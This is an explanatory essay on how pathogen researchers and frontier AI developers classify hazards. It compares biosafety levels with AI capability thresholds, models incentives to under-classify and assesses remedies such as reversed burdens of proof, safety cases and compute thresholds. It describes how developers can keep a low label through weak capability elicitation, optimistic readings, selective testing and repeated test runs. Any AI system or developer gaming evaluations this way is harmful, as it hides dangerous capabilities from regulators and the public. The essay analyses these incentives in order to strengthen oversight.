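# Incentives for honest hazard classification in pathogen research and frontier AI

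## How hazardous work is classified, and why the label tends to come out low

Hazard classification means sorting scientific work into categories by how much harm it could do, so that more dangerous work gets stronger safeguards. Biologists who study pathogens classify experiments, and companies that build artificial intelligence classify models, especially "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. In both fields, the category determines what safeguards or review the work must have.

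The people who classify hazardous work are mostly the people who want to do it. A virologist makes the first judgment about her own experiment, and an AI company judges its own model. The more restrictive of two categories, or the high label, can mean a more expensive laboratory, months of delay or no permission at all, while the less restrictive one, or the low label, lets the work go ahead. Under-classification, which means placing work in a lower category than the evidence supports, can happen without anyone lying.

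Reformers have proposed six remedies. A regulator could make developers prove that their work is safe, presume that work above a fixed threshold is hazardous, punish low labels that turn out to be wrong, limit the liability of those who disclose a hazard promptly, protect insiders who report a false label, or pay for the evaluation. Which of these would help depends on how the label comes out low.

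### Risk groups and biosafety levels

American biologists use two four-step scales that are easy to confuse. Risk groups describe microbes, while biosafety levels describe a laboratory's practices, equipment and building. The table condenses the descriptions in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress.

| | Risk group (the microbe) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
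|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not associated with disease in healthy adults | Open benches and standard practices |
| 2 | Disease that is rarely serious; prevention or treatment often available | Restricted access during work; safety cabinets or similar equipment for anything that may splash or form an aerosol |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment may be available | Special engineering, for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled |
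| 4 | Serious or lethal disease; usually no prevention or treatment | Strictest containment, for exotic agents that are frequently fatal |

A microbe's risk group and the containment level for work with it often match, but they can differ. Under the April 2024 guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with engineered genetic material, the lead scientist starts from the microbe's risk group and then considers what the experiment will do with it. The scientist also considers the infectious dose, the route of spread, the quantity and whether a vaccine is available. Dengue viruses belong to risk group 2, and a laboratory may grow them at level 2, but NIH recommends higher containment for experiments that infect animals or study transmission. A strain that has irreversibly lost known virulence factors may qualify for lower containment than its parent.

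All of this takes judgment, and NIH acknowledges that "risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process." The national biosafety manual, which NIH publishes jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), does not remove the subjectivity. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes its recommendations as advisory and explains that no single document could identify every combination of risks and precautions.

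The investigator assesses the risk first, and then a biosafety committee at the same institution makes its own assessment and approves or rejects the plan. The committee's review is a real check, but the guidelines require investigators to submit only experiments in certain listed categories and exempt the rest. An investigator who wrongly decides that an experiment is exempt may therefore never submit it to the committee. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy meant to replace the guidelines, keeps the investigator's initial assessment followed by the committee's independent one. In it, NIH also invites comment on whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified agents.

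A higher label can make a project much harder to carry out. In 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service, the federal register for work with the most dangerous agents listed 187 organizations with level 3 laboratories and only 8 with level 4 laboratories. Laboratories that do not handle those agents need not register, so the true totals may be higher. A scientist whose project moves from level 3 to level 4 may have to take it to another institution. Privately funded work mostly falls outside the federal rules.

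Investigators also make the first assessment when the question is whether the work should happen at all, rather than how to contain it. Under a policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July, applicants for federal funds must determine whether their work is, or may be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to the answer in writing. The term covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could do serious harm to society. For a new proposal, applicants must predict the answer, because nobody has run the experiment yet.

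### Capability thresholds in AI

In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which introduced AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely after" the US biosafety levels. The policy was the earliest frontier safety framework, the usual name for an AI developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding when it finds them. It centers on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

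By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the parallel with biology had become fairly close. Capability thresholds, like risk groups, described how dangerous a model was, while AI Safety Level Standards, like biosafety levels, described the technical and operational measures around it. A model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. It crossed CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state program that already had its own experts. Anthropic dropped the escalating tiers when it redesigned the policy in February 2026, but kept the level 3 protections already in place.

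Other developers use similar classifications under different names. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them define capability thresholds. OpenAI has two. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft grades each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. Meta grades risk as moderate, high or critical, and has committed to stop developing a model at the critical level if it cannot reduce the risk. xAI relies more than most on numerical scores.

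Developers test a model to find out whether it has reached a capability threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate the steps of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a standard set of biology questions. Staff then had to decide whether the results, taken together, showed that the model had the ability the threshold describes.

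AI developers classify hazards with less outside guidance and review than biologists do. A virologist can look up the parent virus in a published list of risk groups, but there is no such list for new AI models, and developers discover a model's abilities only by testing it. The frameworks also don't give any outside body the routine power that a biosafety committee has to approve or reject the developer's assessment. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, but each developer still defines the thresholds and assesses its own models against them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund find that Anthropic publishes more about its risks under its redesigned policy but is still, for the most part, "grading its own homework".

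### Three routes to a low label

The crudest way to get a low label is to lie. A virologist might sign a form denying that her modified virus spreads more easily, when her data show that it does. A company might get an alarming result on a bioweapons test and report a reassuring one. Someone knows the truth, colleagues usually know it too, and notebooks, test logs and emails may record it. An investigator with the power to demand documents could therefore find evidence of the lie, or an uneasy employee could report it.

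A developer can avoid all that by not testing for the dangerous ability, since there is then no result to hide. A half-hearted test works nearly as well, because an AI model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Testers who accept a model's refusals at face value, or give it no tools, will see less than a determined misuser could get out of it. The remedy is "full capability elicitation", which means testing in a way that does not underestimate the model. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks address elicitation, while nine include commitments on when or how often to test. A company may test more thoroughly than its framework requires, but the wording still matters. Amazon, for example, promises safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, that promise does not cover a model that nobody has evaluated, although Amazon's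 framework also covers elicitation and the timing of tests.

In biology, testing a hazard before classifying it is sometimes a bad idea, because the experiment that would show whether a modified virus spreads more easily may be the one that needs a classification. Regulators can still keep assessors from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. NIH's draft policy specifies that an agent missing from the lists for risk groups 2 to 4 does not fall into group 1 by default. For an organism built from several sources, assessors must begin by assuming that each genetic sequence will function as it did in its original host.

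The remaining way a label comes out low is that people read ambiguous evidence optimistically, which can happen even if nobody lies or skips a test. How much help to a would-be weapon maker counts as "significant" is a matter of judgment. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. Two competent people can look at the same trial and disagree about whether the help was meaningful. If one answer would burden the company heavily and the other would not burden it at all, more people there will tend to favor the second.

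The ambiguity can last a long time. Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections in May 2025, when it no longer felt able to argue convincingly that the risk in question was low. More than nine months later, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomized trial whose results it had not yet published. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it, unable to make a good case that a model is safe or to convince the world that it is dangerous.

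A policy that addresses one route to a low label can miss the others. A fine for false statements does little about a company that honestly reports the results of a weak test. A duty to test addresses that problem but doesn't change how the results are interpreted.

### Pressure on risk assessment at Anthropic

Direct testimony about how developers read ambiguous results is scarce, so Karnofsky's February 2026 account is unusually valuable. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, and led the work on the third version. He wrote in his own name, not for the company. He recalls that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to find that the company's safeguards were on track to be strong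 enough.

Karnofsky's explanation concerns what a high classification would have required of Anthropic. He was worried about two thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, the second of which described a model able to accelerate AI progress dramatically. People at Anthropic generally took the policy to mean that, once a model crossed either threshold, the company would have to protect it against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in the time available. The company could pause development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years.

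A finding that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been, in Karnofsky's words, "extremely damaging to the company". He also thought it would have done the public little good, because the evidence was still ambiguous and outsiders would mostly have seen a pause by one company as a false alarm. So the staff who assessed the models faced a severe penalty for reporting that a threshold had been crossed, and could see little benefit from doing so.

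Karnofsky doesn't think the pressure changed any label, saying "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls". He adds that he did feel the pressure and wishes the company were not in that position.

Karnofsky had a reason to emphasize this pressure, since he had spent about a year arguing for a new policy and the distortion of risk assessment was one of his arguments. But a senior employee gains little by telling the public that his company's safety judgments were under strain, so his testimony about the pressure deserves considerable weight, at least for one company. His testimony that the judgments were reasonable deserves less, because he took part in the process and this kind of pressure affects people's sense of what is reasonable. Williams and Freund also describe an incentive not to declare the higher thresholds, but they are reporting Anthropic's own justification for the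 redesign, so their account is not independent evidence.

Anthropic accepted a label that required demanding safeguards in May 2025, under the same policy, which also suggests that the burden of safeguards is what pushes labels down. The main safeguard for that label was robust defenses against users who try to trick a model into helping with weapons. Karnofsky describes it as ambitious but achievable, and describes the safeguards for the next thresholds as not close to achievable. One case cannot settle much, but Anthropic accepted the high label when it could meet the requirements, and its staff felt the strain of thresholds whose requirements it could not meet.

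### The labeling inequality

The pressure can be put in a short formula. A self-interested developer picks a wrong low label when

H > q(F + R)

H is the extra cost to the developer of taking the high label instead of the low one. For an AI company, it includes delayed sales, extra security and customers lost to stricter safeguards. For a laboratory, it might be a new building or a lost grant. The chance of being caught is q, and F is the penalty that a regulator or funder then imposes. R is every other loss from being caught, such as lawsuits, canceled contracts and damage to the developer's reputation. R also includes the cost of installing the missing safeguards if discovery forces the developer to do so.

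The formula compares a developer's expected losses from honest and false labeling. A developer that labels honestly always loses H. One that labels falsely loses F + R if it is caught and nothing otherwise, so if the probability of being caught is q, its expected loss is q(F + R). Whenever q(F + R) is less than H, the developer expects to lose more by labeling honestly.

Take an invented AI developer whose new model has in fact crossed a capability threshold. The high label would cost it $100 million. It has a 5% chance of being caught with the low one, and would then face a $1 million penalty and $50 million in other losses. The expected cost of the wrong label is

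0.05 × ($1 million + $50 million) = $2.55 million.

Honest classification has about 39 times the expected cost of under-classifying, so a purely self-interested developer under-classifies. Better detection alone would not change that, because a developer certain of being caught would still save $100 million and lose only $51 million. If detection stayed at 5%, the penalty and other losses would together have to exceed $2 billion before the honest label became cheaper. These figures are made up, and real ones could favor honesty far more. They illustrate how little a penalty matters when it is small relative to the cost of the high label and unlikely to be imposed.

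So far we have assumed that the developer knows its label is wrong. If its staff instead see only a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected cost of the low label falls to 30% of $2.55 million, or $765,000, and the label becomes more tempting. In practice the expected cost would probably fall further, because a regulator would struggle to prove that an optimistic reading was wrong at the time. A careful test might settle the question, but it would also leave a record that an inspector or a court could find. That would raise q, which gives the developer a reason not to run the test.

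The formula leaves out the harm that a misclassified pathogen or model might do to everyone else. That harm affects the decision only to the extent that the law, the courts or the market make it part of F or R. This is the basic case for outside intervention, and it holds even if scientists and AI companies mean well.

The formula leaves out motives other than self-interest. Many scientists would refuse to sign a false form whatever they stood to gain. Professional norms matter too, since a virologist who cuts corners on containment risks the respect of her peers even if no regulator finds out. If Karnofsky is right about the calls at Anthropic, his colleagues resisted this kind of incentive. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the pressure on developers, but not that every developer will give in to it. It also leaves out honest error. Someone who misjudges a hazard in good faith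 has not weighed the penalty against the gain, so a larger F will help only if it makes such people check their work more carefully.

Of the six remedies, penalties raise F and safe harbors lower H. Whistleblower protection and evaluation at the regulator's expense raise q. Presumptive thresholds also raise q, because outsiders can check a simple test. Shifting the burden of proof reduces what a developer saves by avoiding H, because the developer must then pay for the evidence that earns the low label.

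## Making the developer prove that the work is not hazardous

Most rules on hazardous work presume that the work is safe. A developer keeps a low-hazard label until somebody finds evidence of danger, and the developer is usually best placed to look for it. A company that never tests its model therefore keeps the label and saves the cost of testing.

Reversing the burden of proof removes that advantage. If work carries the high label until the developer shows that it belongs under the low one, a company that doesn't test always pays H, the extra cost of the high label, instead of paying it only when an inspector catches it. Companies with harmless work have a reason to produce evidence, and they can do so more cheaply than any regulator because they have the model or the virus and the staff who know it. The regulator no longer has to search for hazards that developers would rather not find.

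*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risks from AI, argues that frontier safety frameworks based on tests for dangerous capabilities put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because they let developers build ever larger models until a danger has appeared. It proposes prohibiting development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer provides affirmative evidence of safety.

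### The unraveling argument

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers who could keep quiet about the quality of their goods might reveal it anyway. Economists call the result unraveling, because sellers disclose quality one at a time, starting with the seller whose goods are best.

Three hypothetical AI developers, A, B and C, have models with hazard scores of 1, 5 and 9. The regulator knows the three scores but not which model has which. For every point of hazard it expects in a model, it requires the developer to spend $10 million on safeguards. Each developer can either prove its own score at no cost or stay silent.

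| Developers still silent | Hazard the regulator expects of each | Cost of silence | Cost to the safest of them if it proves its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5 | $50 million | $10 million (A) |
| B and C | 7 | $70 million | $50 million (B) |
| C | 9 | $90 million | $90 million (C) |

If all three developers stay silent, the regulator assumes each has the average score, 5, and each pays $50 million. A proves that its score is 1, because it then pays only $10 million. The regulator now knows that the silent developers are B and C, whose average is 7, so staying silent would cost each of them $70 million. B saves $20 million by proving that its score is 5. Only C is still silent, so the regulator can infer that its score is 9. C gains nothing by withholding its evidence, and the regulator has learned all three scores without ordering anyone to disclose them.

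The argument works only if the regulator can verify the evidence. If C could write a convincing report that its score was 1, the regulator would learn nothing from C's report or from A's honest one.

Disclosure must also be cheap. Suppose proof costs $30 million. A still discloses, since $10 million plus $30 million is less than $50 million. B would now pay $80 million to disclose but only $70 million to stay silent, so it stays silent, and the regulator cannot tell a moderate hazard from a severe one.

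Finally, developers must expect the regulator to draw the adverse inference, which means treating silence as a sign that the work is hazardous. If the regulator treats silent developers as harmless, B and C have good reason to stay silent. The inference is hard to draw when a developer might honestly have no evidence, because silence could then mean that the developer doesn't know of a hazard rather than that it is hiding one. Under a reversed burden of proof, the regulator doesn't have to work out why the evidence is missing, because the work gets the high label whether the developer hid a bad result, ran no test or ran an inconclusive one.

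### How strict the proof must be

Unraveling assumes conclusive evidence, but real tests are sometimes wrong. Some hazardous work will pass by luck, so a developer that knows its work is hazardous may still pay for the test and hope to pass. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) calculates how strict the standard of proof must be to discourage such gambles. The paper calls the regulator, who sets the conditions, the "principal", and the applicant, who privately knows how good its product is, the "agent".

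Their example is a drug trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of useless ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a drug it knows to be useless can expect only $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million, an average profit of $40 million. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. Cutting the rate of false approvals from 5% to 0.5% would make applying with a useless drug unprofitable on average again.

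In general, a standard deters applicants who know that their product is bad only if

p × V ≤ C

where p is the chance that a bad product passes, V is the value of passing and C is the cost of the test. No error rate is strict or lax in itself, since everything depends on the stakes. Bates and colleagues apply the condition to three simplified versions of the procedures of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming trials that cost $50 million in all. The table gives the average profit or loss from submitting a placebo.

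| What the regulator requires | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Success in one trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | about 0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

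For hazard classification, V equals H, the amount the developer saves by getting the low label. The hypothetical company in the last section, which would lose $100 million from a high label, would pay for a $1 million evaluation of a hazardous model unless the model had at most a 1% chance of passing. A frontier model with billions of dollars in expected sales would need a far stricter standard.

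Nobody knows p, the false-approval rate, for an AI evaluation. In a drug trial, a statistician can fix this rate in advance by choosing the number of patients and the cutoff. But the chance that a dangerous model passes a set of biology tests depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its dangerous capabilities, and the testers work for the developer. Bates and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that applicants cannot secretly influence the result.

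Past a certain point, demanding stricter proof only keeps out harmless work. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models applicants who know how good their product is and choose how large a trial to run. It identifies a critical standard, at which a product exactly as good as those already on sale would just break even. At that standard nobody with a worse product applies, so tightening it further only turns away good products, especially those that would earn little. For a cancer drug with revenue of around $5 billion, the paper puts the critical error rate between 10% and 20%, well above the FDA's customary 5%.

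The result assumes that applicants know the truth about their products and act on calculated self-interest, and scientists often do neither. It is still relevant to the objection that reversing the burden of proof would delay harmless research. A university laboratory gains little money from a low hazard classification, so a standard of proof strict enough for a frontier AI company could end many of the laboratory's harmless projects and deter almost no dangerous ones. The standard should therefore be stricter for developers who gain more from a low classification.

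Regulators often don't know that value, or how confident an applicant is. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes a menu of tests at different costs. An applicant's choice of test partly reveals how likely it thinks its product is to be bad, which it might not answer truthfully if a regulator asked.

### "No data, no market"

The European Union has tried reversing the burden of proof on a very large scale. Under its older rules, roughly 100,000 chemicals already on the market in 1981 could stay there unless the authorities found a problem. The authorities had to choose which ones to investigate, and from 1993 they selected only about 140 for detailed risk assessment.

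A regulation known as REACH, which came into force in 2007, moved the work to industry. Under an article headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or import a chemical in quantities of one tonne or more a year until it has registered the chemical with the European Chemicals Agency. To register, it must submit a dossier of safety information, and the required tests become more demanding as the tonnage rises. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. A company's dossier contains much less than an official risk assessment, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. But because companies had to register their chemicals to stay in the market, they supplied information on thousands of chemicals that the old system would never have reached.

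Much of that information was poor. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency checked 286 dossiers against the legal requirements and found important safety information missing from 211 of them, or 74%. The agency picks dossiers that look deficient, so the figure overstates the problem across all registrations. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the country's environment agency screened nearly 2,000 dossiers for chemicals made or imported in the largest quantities. In the results, published in 2015, more than half failed at least one of the requirements examined.

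Companies seldom left the forms blank, but they often argued that a test was unnecessary or used results from a similar chemical, a method called read-across. REACH permits both, partly to spare laboratory animals. The company must justify doing so, however, and many of the justifications were weak.

The design of the rule explains much of the result. When a dossier arrives, the agency checks that it is complete, but the law specifically excludes the quality of the data from that check. The law originally required the agency to examine at least 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band more closely, and the European Commission raised that minimum to 20% in 2020. When a dossier fails this closer examination, the agency asks for the missing information, and the company can usually keep selling the chemical while it produces that information, which may take years. The regulator therefore draws the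 unraveling argument's adverse inference from an absent dossier but not from a bad one, and nearly all companies responded by submitting something.

### The ASL-3 activation of May 2025

The clearest case of a reversed burden of proof in AI is one that Anthropic imposed on itself. Under an earlier version of its scaling policy, the company could keep a model under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) only if its staff made the "required showing". They had to identify the most likely ways that someone could misuse the model and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed for them. They also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and to forecast whether further training would change the result. If the showing failed, the company would act as though the model had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic anticipated "a substantial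 period" in which staff could neither demonstrate that models were close to a threshold nor rule the risk out.

Anthropic classified Claude Opus 4 at level 3 as a precaution. It had not determined that the model needed level 3 protections, but it could not rule this out. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests that stand in for steps toward a chemical or biological weapon. Some outside testers told the company that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Claude Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold, so it stayed at level 2.

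Because of the label, Anthropic added AI classifiers that monitor prompts and answers and block a narrow range of harmful ones, which takes extra computing power. It also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and set up a process for exempting vetted customers. In its announcement, the company mentioned more than 100 security controls and acknowledged that the classifiers may sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold, so it had a commercial reason to keep testing.

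Opus 4's label depended on which classification was the default. There was still no compelling evidence of high risk months later, so Opus 4 would have kept the low label under a rule of "safe until shown hazardous".

This case was an easy test of the remedy, though. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary. The company had already paid much of the cost of the high label by the time the evaluators reported on Opus 4, so little money depended on the results. The policy also left the final decision to insiders, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer.

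Anthropic did not keep the same burden for more demanding thresholds. Its old policy required an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels, once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Williams and Freund point out that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that every frontier developer should provide a "strong argument" for safety, but it does not commit Anthropic to providing one unilaterally. A company that sets its own burden of proof can drop it when it no longer wants to accept the consequences of failing to meet it.

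### Safety cases and the problem of proving a negative

Reformers who want a binding version usually ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Clymer and colleagues, who adapted it to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), count six British industries that use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing safety cases in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a case that each run was acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval in advance, as some high-risk biological experiments already do.

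AI companies were slow to take up the idea. In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) noted that no frontier company had yet published a safety case. Researchers had mostly produced sketches. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one on offensive cyber capabilities that the UK AI Safety Institute helped write.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers need only show that the risk is below a limit set by the regulator. This answers critics of the whole approach, who say that nobody can prove a negative, because no number of failed attempts to build a weapon with a model's help can establish that the next attempt will fail too. Nuclear regulators already work this way. A reactor's designer must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. For AI-enabled biological weapons, the paper suggests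 a limit of 1 in 100,000, purely as an illustration.

The answer is right in principle, but such a small number is hard to support. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but AI models have no equivalent. Testing alone will not support it either. To be 95% confident that a given kind of misuse succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester would need about 300,000 failed attempts in a row, all resembling what real attackers would try. Wasil and colleagues therefore want evidence about a model's internal workings and training as well as its behavior, but in 2024 they knew of no finding about the internal workings that would meaningfully strengthen such a case.

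In practice, developers show that a model lacks a dangerous ability by showing that it fails at something easier. Under its old policy, Anthropic treated a model as safely below both of its thresholds for automated AI research if the model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, since a model that cannot do such tasks cannot replace a researcher. This argument takes little work to make, and outsiders can check it, but it stops working once models pass the easier test. Developers then have to argue directly that the model lacks the dangerous ability, with much weaker evidence.

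A virologist may find that the experiment that would show whether her work is hazardous could itself be hazardous. She could begin under the stricter containment and move to a lower level when the results justify it. This is the most practical way to reverse the burden of proof, provided that she has access to a stricter laboratory.

### Slanted evidence

A developer that must prove its case has a strong reason to test, but also a reason to choose tests it expects to pass. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several forms of safety argument, some of which give the developer ample room to do this. In one, the developer argues that a system follows its safety framework and that no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. This is close to circular if the developer also wrote the framework. In another, the developer infers that a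 system is safe because it resembles one already known to be safe. This is the same read-across method that chemical companies have used even when the resemblance was weak.

Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what its writers had already decided. They think AI safety cases risk becoming such an exercise, because developers tend to write them after a model is finished, based on tests in which nothing went wrong. Aircraft are safe, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

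Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic supports both sides. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he expects staff to find it easier to be honest in the company's new risk reports, which describe the level of risk, than in a safety case, which is meant to show that the company has met a standard. Yet writing even a one-sided document can make people more careful if they expect someone to read the next one. Karnofsky found the written case for the ASL-3 safeguards useful because assembling it exposed the weakest points, and because colleagues who later wanted to loosen a protection knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

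A developer can slant the evidence more subtly by testing until the result looks good. If a bad product has a 5% chance of passing a test, a developer that may run the test ten times and report the best result has a 40% chance of reporting a pass. Repeating a drug trial costs millions of dollars, but repeating a test on an AI model can cost very little. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the work of Bates and colleagues to applicants who gather evidence over time and stop when it suits them.

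The solution is a running score that starts at 1 and rises or falls with each result. It is designed so that a bad product's average score never exceeds 1, no matter when the developer stops. A bad product therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. So a developer that pays $1 million to enter the process, and would save $100 million with the low label, should need a score of 100.

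With this method, a developer gains nothing by choosing a lucky moment to stop testing. But the method cannot correct for runs that the developer leaves out of the score, or for testers who never seriously tried to make the model misbehave. Somebody outside the company has to see all the results and know how to repeat the tests to catch those problems. Anthropic now takes a similar view of the whole industry, saying that third parties would ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. The European experience suggests that these third parties must also be able to withhold the low-hazard label while a case is deficient, because a developer that keeps the label in the meantime has little reason to fix the case quickly.

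## Presuming hazard above a fixed threshold or on a fixed list

A developer that has to prove its case still picks the tests and writes the argument. A regulator can remove much of that freedom by basing the high-hazard label on a simple fact, such as the size of a training run or the name of a virus. An official can check such a fact without expertise in machine learning or virology.

A fixed threshold or list makes all three routes to a low label harder. Because the label doesn't depend on a test, developers and laboratories gain nothing by skipping one and have no ambiguous results to read optimistically. They could still lie, but their claims could be checked against records such as the invoices and electricity bills from a large training run or a laboratory's freezer inventory.

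Under the European chemical rules, the duty to register depends on a tonnage threshold. Tonnage is a poor measure of toxicity, but it is hard to dispute. Regulators of AI and pathogens have also accepted a cruder measure of hazard to get a label that developers can't easily argue with. Often the rule is a rebuttable presumption, which treats work that meets the test as hazardous unless the developer proves otherwise.

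### Training compute

The usual trigger in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission online text, current to July 27, 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as one with "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

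Anyone with two numbers can estimate a language model's training compute. The standard approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. The hardware provides a separate check. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days, so an inspector could compare the company's figure with its chip records.

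Under *Article 52* (in the Commission's text), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. *Recital 112* (in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act) justifies the second condition by noting that companies allocate compute in advance, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. A test of the finished model could not give notice this early.

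The provider can contest the label when it notifies the Commission. It must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company might argue that most of its compute went into a training method that failed. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps the label. The burden of proof is again reversed, but only above the threshold, so the Commission has far fewer cases to read.

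The Commission may also give the label to a model below the threshold, based on other criteria. *Annex 13*, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, capability test results and the number of users. A provider that objects to such a designation can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

However, the presumption establishes only that a model needs a serious risk assessment, which the provider then carries out. The provider can still interpret the results of its bioweapons tests optimistically, even if it cannot dispute how much compute it used for training.

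Two American states set the figure ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and use it to decide which developers their laws cover. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law presumes that a model above the threshold is dangerous, so developers have no presumption to rebut. California also applies a revenue test. Among developers that train such models, only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and the rest have lighter duties. Revenue is even easier to check than compute, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

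### Efficiency gains and runs that stop short

Compute measures effort, and developers keep getting more ability from the same effort. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news analysis, describes three developments that undermine the threshold. Training methods have become more efficient. Developers can "distill" a large model by training a small one on its answers, which transfers much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. And reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after its main training, can add a lot of ability for relatively little extra compute.

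Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued after December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, a model as good as one that then took 10²⁵ operations to train would need only about 4.4 × 10²³ by the end of 2026, less than a twentieth of the Act's threshold.

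This does not necessarily mean that the EU should lower the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, which use more compute every year. By that definition the threshold should rise, or it will cover models that have become ordinary. But a model that can help a novice make a weapon is no less dangerous because better models exist, so for that hazard the threshold should fall, and a single threshold can't do both. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds when technical progress makes it necessary, but as of July 2026 the compute threshold was still 10²⁵.

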